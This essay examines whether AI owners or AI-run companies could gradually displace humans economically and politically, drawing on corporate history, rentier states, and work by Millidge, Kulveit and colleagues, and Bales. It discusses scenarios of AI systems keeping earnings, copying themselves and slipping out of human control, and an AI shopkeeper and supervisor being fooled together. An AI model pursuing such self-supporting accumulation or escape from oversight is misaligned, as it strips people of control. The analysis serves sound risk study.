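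The result depends on complete markets, in which investors can trade on every possible event and borrow against all their future income. Real markets are incomplete, since hardly anyone can sell a lifetime of future wages to pay for a bad bet. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and less accurate investors may survive. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold if the economy grows too quickly, as it might during an AI boom.

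Even where the result holds, it may take a very long time to matter. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) put realistic numbers into a similar model and called the process "excessively slow". Yan also found that slight differences in preferences could let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market. AI owners' ability to reinvest nearly everything is therefore a stronger reason to expect them to take over than their superior intelligence.

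### Why corporations did not displace households

Corporations already have some of these advantages, since they can last indefinitely and save on an enormous scale. *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2017) found that corporate saving, the profit companies keep after paying workers, lenders, taxes and dividends, rose from about 9% of world output in 1980 to almost 14% in 2015, while household saving fell. By 2015, corporate saving was enough to fund nearly two thirds of global investment.

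This did not take wealth away from households, because they own most corporate shares, directly or through funds and pensions. When a company keeps $1 billion of profit and invests it sensibly, the value of its shares rises by about $1 billion.

Companies in the S&P 500 also paid their shareholders a record $1.685 trillion in the year to September 2025, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*. About $665 billion of this was dividends, and the rest was share buybacks.

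Individual companies don't usually last long either. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that, whatever their age, about half disappeared within the next ten and a half years. At that rate, only one in about 700 would last a century. But many disappeared in mergers, and the buyer kept the capital. When a company fails, creditors and then shareholders take whatever is left. Companies' short lives have therefore limited the size of individual companies more than total corporate wealth.

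An AI owner without shareholders would make no payouts and have no shares for people to hold, so its savings would add nothing to any household's wealth. It could still go bankrupt or lose a lawsuit, but nobody could take it over. If it closed with money left over, the state might claim the money as ownerless property.

Like ownerless AI companies, monasteries and foundations have no shareholders, but monks spent much of their income on food and drink, and foundations make grants. If ownerless AI companies had to pay out 5% of their assets a year, as American private foundations do, their growth rate would fall by about 5 percentage points, enough to cancel the advantage that would otherwise give them half the world's capital in 92 years.

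### Who owns the machines in recent models

Economists have begun to model economies in which AI does most of the work, and their results depend heavily on who owns the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human workers at once and that human households receive the AI workers. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of them. People therefore save more beforehand to secure a larger share, but because everyone does this, no one's share grows. Interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

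In Wossnig's model, capital can belong to households, the state or foreigners. A country that imports its AI pays licence fees to the foreign owners, who gradually acquire about 70% of its capital, or nearly all of it if the fees grow as automation spreads. A tax on residents' wealth cannot prevent this because the owners live elsewhere, but taxing AI revenue in the country where customers pay for the AI can help. Independent AI owners would have much the same effect as these foreign owners, except that every country would lose capital to them.

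Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself. At first, workers' savings fund part of the spending on new machines, so replacing workers too quickly could leave automation short of funds. The economy reaches *breakaway* when savings from physical capital and AI labour are enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. A shift of income from workers to the owners of AI can help sustain breakaway even if output falls at the same time.

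In Edhan and Hellman's model a separate group owns the AI labour, but the AI owns nothing in any of the three models. *Dos Capital* objects to this kind of assumption and asks why humans should be expected to keep owning the capital once AI systems and robots can do everything. That question is outside the scope of the models, though Wossnig's shows how quickly ownership can shift when income goes to someone outside the household sector.

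### Millidge's case against relying on capital

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning all the machines would not keep humans in control of the economy, even if AI systems never used force. Humans could live on the profits as aristocrats once lived on rent. European aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries.

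One reason was that capital changed form. Thomas Piketty estimated that British farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and is now worth less than a tenth of one year's. Landowners could have moved their money into factories and railways, and some did, but it was hard to know which would succeed. Millidge thinks people would have the same difficulty with AI. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new ones.

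Millidge also argues that owners never capture all the value their capital creates. An investor cannot tell exactly how much each AI agent could afford to pay for capital, so some agents would get it for less than it was worth to them and could invest the difference to grow. Millidge concludes that even if agents kept only 1% of the value each round, the original owners' share would eventually shrink towards zero.

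How long this takes depends on whether AIs take 1% of human capital or 1% of the gains on it. If they took 1% of all human capital in each round, humans would be down to half after 69 rounds. Taking 1% of the gains would be far less serious. Suppose AIs and humans earn the same return, and a fraction *q* of the gains on human capital goes to AIs. Once total capital has grown by a factor *G*, the human share is *G*^(−*q*). If total capital grew a thousandfold, humans would hold 93% of it if *q* were 1%, 50% if *q* were 10%, and 3% if *q* were 50%.

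Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the new value, which would make the last figure look realistic. But the rest currently goes to other humans, such as founders and employees, and would go to AIs only if they could keep money. Value could flow back to humans through taxes or through AIs' purchases of land and energy. If 10% of the gains on human capital went to AIs and 5% of the gains on AI capital went to humans, the human share would settle at a third instead of falling to zero.

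The aristocrats are a debatable example too. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the many families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Both points are reasonable, but the nobles' losses to revolution are little evidence for or against Millidge's argument, which is about peacetime.

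A stronger objection from the same discussion is that humans might own AI systems that reliably work for them. Aristocrats would probably have kept their position if a matching share of industrialists had been devoted to making them richer. Millidge's own remedy is similar. He would allow AI agents that carry out human instructions, but prevent the emergence of AI systems that could copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control.

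Millidge is therefore right that owning most capital today does not guarantee humans a large share later, but the leak he describes is dangerous mainly if AIs can keep what they earn. He accepts that humans might become far richer even as their share shrinks. In the thousandfold expansion with a 50% leak, they would own only 3% of the capital but have about 32 times as much as before.

The case for relying on capital is strongest for people who have a lot of it. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and someone with $1 million spends a constant $50,000 a year. Their wealth keeps growing, and in the long run it approaches half that of an AI owner that started with the same amount and spent nothing. Someone with $100,000, the same spending and no wages would run out of money in just over two years.

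## The gradual disempowerment argument set against the corporate record

People who work for a living can refuse to work, and employers and governments have had to take that into account. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that once AI systems do most of the work, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI tries to seize power. Corporations offer a partial test of this argument, because some became very powerful without being human, but all of them have depended on people.

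### From losing work to losing control

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
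4. AI systems may be better than people at pursuing whatever brings money or power, including things that harm people.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, since money can buy favourable laws and favourable laws bring in more money.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

People have influence because they are needed, which is easy to overlook because it has been true in every society. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and that about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did their work, investors would have less reason to open cafés and more reason to build whatever the new holders of money wanted.

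Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of political rights largely to this need.

People as a whole could lose influence and control even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps human officials may fall behind one that replaces them with AI.

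### Poorer, or only less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Growth can hide relative disempowerment, because a shrinking share of a growing total may still be worth more each year.

People who fall behind AI systems in relative terms can also become poorer in absolute terms if those systems bid for the same land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a family has an income of $40,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on food, rent and heating. Its income then doubles to $80,000, but AI companies push up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost $90,000. The family can no longer afford them, even if films and software have become much cheaper.

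Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a similar distinction for cases where AI systems actively seize power. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. People living on generous payments from an AI-run economy could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and regards the case for expecting them to do so as speculative.

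People can depend on AI without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and replace whoever is in charge. It defines disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence.

### Did companies treat people well because they needed them?

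The conquest of the Banda Islands fits the argument closely. The Dutch East India Company wanted nutmeg and could grow it with settlers and enslaved workers, so it had no commercial reason to spare the islanders it killed or drove out.

But the nutmeg groves could not run without the enslaved workers who came next, and those workers had no rights. In Bengal, the English company depended on peasants for its taxes, yet its officials kept collecting them by force during a famine. Being needed did not protect people who had no way to withhold their labor or taxes.

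Medieval Europe offers a clearer comparison. The Black Death killed at least a third of the English population, and wages rose over the following decades despite laws meant to hold them down, because workers could leave one lord for another. In much of eastern Europe, lords later responded to a labour shortage by binding peasants to the land. Kulveit and colleagues' premise that labour gives people influence therefore holds only where workers are free to leave or organise, so workers in free countries have the most influence to lose.

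Companies also need managers, who have to live among other people. When American states protected them from takeovers in the 1980s, managers used some of their new freedom to pay workers more and keep old factories open. An AI manager would have no neighbours to face after closing a factory. Its developer could train it to be considerate, but people would then depend on the developer's choices, and a company could switch to a harsher model if it were more profitable.

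### Did wealth become lasting political power?

Companies have often turned money into influence, as the East India Company did with loans and jobs and American business does with lobbying. Keeping that influence has been harder. The English monasteries had a combined income about four times the Crown's, and some abbots sat in the House of Lords, but Henry VIII closed every monastery within four years. The East India Company lost its monopolies largely because merchants and manufacturers elsewhere wanted the trade.

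Rich opponents have been one of the main checks on rich companies. An AI economy would still have them, but they might not help people much. Two AI-run companies competing for permission to build a data centre on the same farmland could hire opposing lobbyists and sue each other for years, but neither would want the land used to grow food. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that economic, political and cultural power can check one another without protecting human interests, because the connections that allow these checks can also spread harmful influence.

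"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that countries that restrict AI will lose ground to countries that don't, so that the most powerful economies could end up with the least powerful citizens. The history of company charters supports this prediction. American states dropped their limits on corporations under similar pressure, because companies could get a charter from New Jersey or Delaware instead. But such races do not always happen. Denmark and the United States have had opposite rules on foundations that control companies for more than fifty years, and neither has forced the other to change.

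### What states had that companies lacked

When states took power back from non-human owners, they relied on people the owners did not control. Henry VIII had commissioners to survey the monasteries and judges to condemn abbots. Parliament could give orders to East India Company directors who lived in London. In 1911 the managers of Standard Oil obeyed a court because they faced prison if they refused.

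A government acting against an AI-run company would need someone to find the company's computers, a court to order their seizure and police to enter the building. The computers should be fairly easy to find while advanced AI runs in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. It is less clear who would order and carry out the seizure if AI systems had also replaced many officials and police officers.

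If those systems reliably obeyed the government, it could close a company much faster than Parliament dealt with the East India Company. But if the government rented them from the companies it was supposed to regulate, it would be in the same position as Parliament in 1784, when ministers wanted to control the East India Company but had nobody else to run its territory.

Obedient AI officials would also make the government less dependent on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how much a ruler can harm the population they come from. In 1857 the East India Company's own soldiers rebelled, and the company lost India the next year. British troops put down the rebellion, so the soldiers ended the company's rule without winning power for Indians. The company would have faced no such threat from an army of obedient machines.

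The corporate record is therefore fairly encouraging about whether a state can control companies. It offers much less evidence about whether citizens could control a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues use oil-rich states as their example for that question.

### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from outside sources, such as oil sales, rather than from taxes on its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its citizens have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxes from AI.

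Researchers disagree about whether oil causes authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, in many cases over more than a century, and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980. They argued that foreign oil companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. If they are right, the danger comes from revenue that governments can collect without relying on their citizens, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

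*Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (Menon and Rodgers, 2026) reviews more hopeful evidence about living standards. Studies found that gold mining reduced child deaths in nearby areas and that a copper boom raised household spending near mines in Zambia. These findings concern absolute loss more than political influence, and some of the political evidence in the review is discouraging. In India, unexpected rises in the value of local minerals led voters to elect more politicians facing criminal charges. Indian women gained most near mines that employed many women, and local people gained most where the law made companies reinvest part of their profits in the community. The finding about women supports the idea that being needed matters, and the finding about reinvestment suggests that law can partly substitute for being needed.

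The small Gulf monarchies fit the comparison less well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. Yet the citizens get free health care and well-paid government jobs, while the foreign workers have few rights. Rulers can evidently have reasons, such as family ties, national loyalty and fear of revolt, to share wealth with people whose labour they don't need. But the citizens have little say in how their countries are run, so they are still relatively disempowered.

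Being a democracy before finding oil seems to help. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue since 1982. When politicians asked in 1999 to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, more than four fifths of voters said no. But the governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

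Alaska's dividend illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. People who lose their wages and live on state support depend less on employers but more on the state, which then has economic power over them. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want governments to start taxing AI while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. They propose a surcharge on *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which AI companies already bill.

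The token tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses buying AI to make something else. As long as those consumers were people, the government would have some reason to keep them prosperous. That reason would weaken if AI systems bought more and more for their own purposes.

### Are corporations already a kind of AI?

Several writers think people have been living with artificial intelligence for centuries. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) called corporations artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents, and thought they deserved more attention than the very small risk of a robot takeover. In his 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described them as "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that a company must bring in revenue or fail, whatever else it does, and that it can replace any employee, including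 the chief executive.

The political scientist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), extends the comparison to states. He argues that people began building robots a few hundred years ago, in the form of states and corporations, and handed much of their power to them. He also credits them with making people richer, safer and healthier, so the comparison is not only a warning.

Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replies that companies already behave this way. They lack *insight*, the ability to ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people in charge may have it, but the market does not reward them for using it, so governments have to regulate. Chiang also suggests that technology billionaires fear ruthless machines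 because the billionaires themselves are ruthless. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) calls this an argument about projection, the habit of attributing one's own traits to others. Even if Chiang is right about the billionaires, their psychology is not evidence of how AI systems will behave.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because companies rely on human brains. A company can design a better airliner than any one engineer because it can divide the work among thousands of people. It does much less well when the work cannot be divided. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Employees also think only at human speed, and companies cannot redesign their brains. Directors would refuse a plan that killed everyone, even if it looked profitable, because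 they would die too.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar view using three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mind can surpass humans by thinking faster, by combining many minds or by thinking better. Companies surpass humans only in a limited sense, mainly by combining many minds.

The AI researcher Katja Grace uses the comparison to argue for optimism, since corporations are far more capable than individuals and do not share all of humanity's goals, yet have not destroyed humanity. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and so are the better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do. Grace's argument also depends on companies having human staff, a point Yudkowsky emphasises. If companies have been tolerable because people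 run them, their record is weak evidence that companies run without people would be tolerable too.

Stross and Chiang are most useful on incentives, because a company run by AI would face the same pressure to make money as any other. Yudkowsky is more useful on abilities. If companies already cause harm with cautious, slow and divided humans in charge, removing the limits those humans impose is unlikely to make companies safer.

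### Four differences that matter

| | Corporations so far | Companies run by AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | People who can refuse, resign or tell the police | Few or no people |
| Speed | Hours to months for a decision | Seconds, at any time of day |
| Copying | Years to train a new manager | Minutes to copy an agent, if there is enough computing power |
| Coordination | Employees with interests of their own | Copies that may share goals, and also weaknesses |

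*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Replacing only some of a company's staff could still weaken employees' check on misconduct. A company that replaces 1,000 employees with 20 people and their AI assistants needs only 20 people to go along with a fraud, and has 980 fewer who might report it.

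Speed affects who can control whom. Because letters travelled slowly, the East India Company's officers could start wars before the directors could stop them. An AI-run company could keep its distant branches under constant control, while a legislature would still need months to pass a law. Regulators could also use AI to work faster, but courts and parliaments are slow partly to give people time to object.

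If AI agents could be copied cheaply, a successful company could expand without recruiting anyone, although it would still have to pay for chips and electricity. Copying would also make some punishments pointless. A business loses a corrupt manager's skills and contacts when the manager goes to prison, but it would lose almost nothing if one copy of an agent were deleted and the others knew the same things.

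Coordination may be the most important difference between AI agents and earlier non-human owners. The East India companies lost fortunes to their own employees, and lawyers and relatives drained the Thellusson trust. This dishonesty and waste limited how much wealth and power these owners could build up. Copies of one agent have no separate families or bank accounts, so they may have less reason to steal from one another. But a trick that fools one copy would probably fool the others, so they could also fail together, as the AI shopkeeper and its AI supervisor did at Anthropic's office shop.

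### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops in which each loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička says they omit loops that work in the opposite direction, in which people angered by their losses organise and change how companies and governments use AI. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, for example, may be better than the United States at cushioning workers against job losses.

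Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology. It could happen before the most advanced AI arrives, because people would be responding to what they expected.

His historical examples are the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, farm workers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The government crushed both movements, sending thousands of troops against the Luddites and making it a capital crime to break textile machines. The Swing riots still had some effect. Farmers in some areas were slow to bring the machines back, and Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, the year before Parliament extended the vote.

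This is good evidence that workers who are losing their jobs can still change a political system. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of why rulers listen, since unrest frightened a ruling class that had only human soldiers to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make it much harder. Neither side has much evidence about this, because no government has yet had an army of autonomous weapons. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order.

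### The power to vote and regulate

People may not need to revolt if they can vote. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Retired people are a large group who mostly supply no labour, yet in many democracies they are among the voters politicians least want to offend. Voters have also recently shown some independence on these issues. Montana's voters approved a ban on corporate election spending in 2026, and AI companies' political spending had disappointing results the same year.

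The example of pensioners weakens the claim that political influence depends on being useful, but does not refute it. Most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so pensioners have allies whom the economy needs. If hardly anyone worked, voters would have no such allies.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials might need more AI to check the answers. A government that no longer relied on its citizens' work and taxes would lose less by curtailing their rights.

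*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which governments focus on visible crises, so they neglect slow problems and hand more decisions to AI to save time. The officials who could have questioned those decisions leave or lose their skills. In Sahoo's simulations, people lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt some of the usual safeguards. The mechanism is plausible, but these estimates come from the simulation's assumptions, not data on real governments.

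Voters would be in a stronger position if they acted while governments still depended on human officials and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems can own. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. That is a reason to expect evasion, but governments have long enforced many expensive rules, including taxes.

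### An AI representative for everyone

People might keep up with AI-run institutions if each had an AI system that faithfully represented their interests. It could read a new law, negotiate with an employer or warn its owner about a misleading contract. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this, but Kulveit has since argued that it would not be enough, because companies and governments would have AI representatives too.

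Suppose Clara disputes a bill with her insurer. Today the insurer can afford better lawyers, but they have human brains like hers, and she sometimes thinks of something they missed. If both sides use AI, she might spend $5 on computing while the insurer spends $5,000. The insurer's extra computing would make little difference in a dispute over a simple billing error but could decide a complicated lawsuit.

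Kulveit also expects companies to coordinate better than individuals, because a company can give all its AI systems the same goal and information, while each citizen's representative works for a different person. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state designed to strengthen its citizens. Such a state could, for instance, give everyone an equally capable representative and let the representatives debate policy in a vast assembly. It would also have to stop richer people and companies from using more powerful systems to get their way outside the assembly.

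A good reply on coordination is that individuals have the most to gain from AI help because they coordinate so badly now. If an insurer overcharges 10,000 customers by $300 each, hardly any would find it worth suing alone. Their AI representatives could find one another in an afternoon and bring a single claim for $3 million. The customers would still need a court willing to hear the case and able to make the insurer pay.
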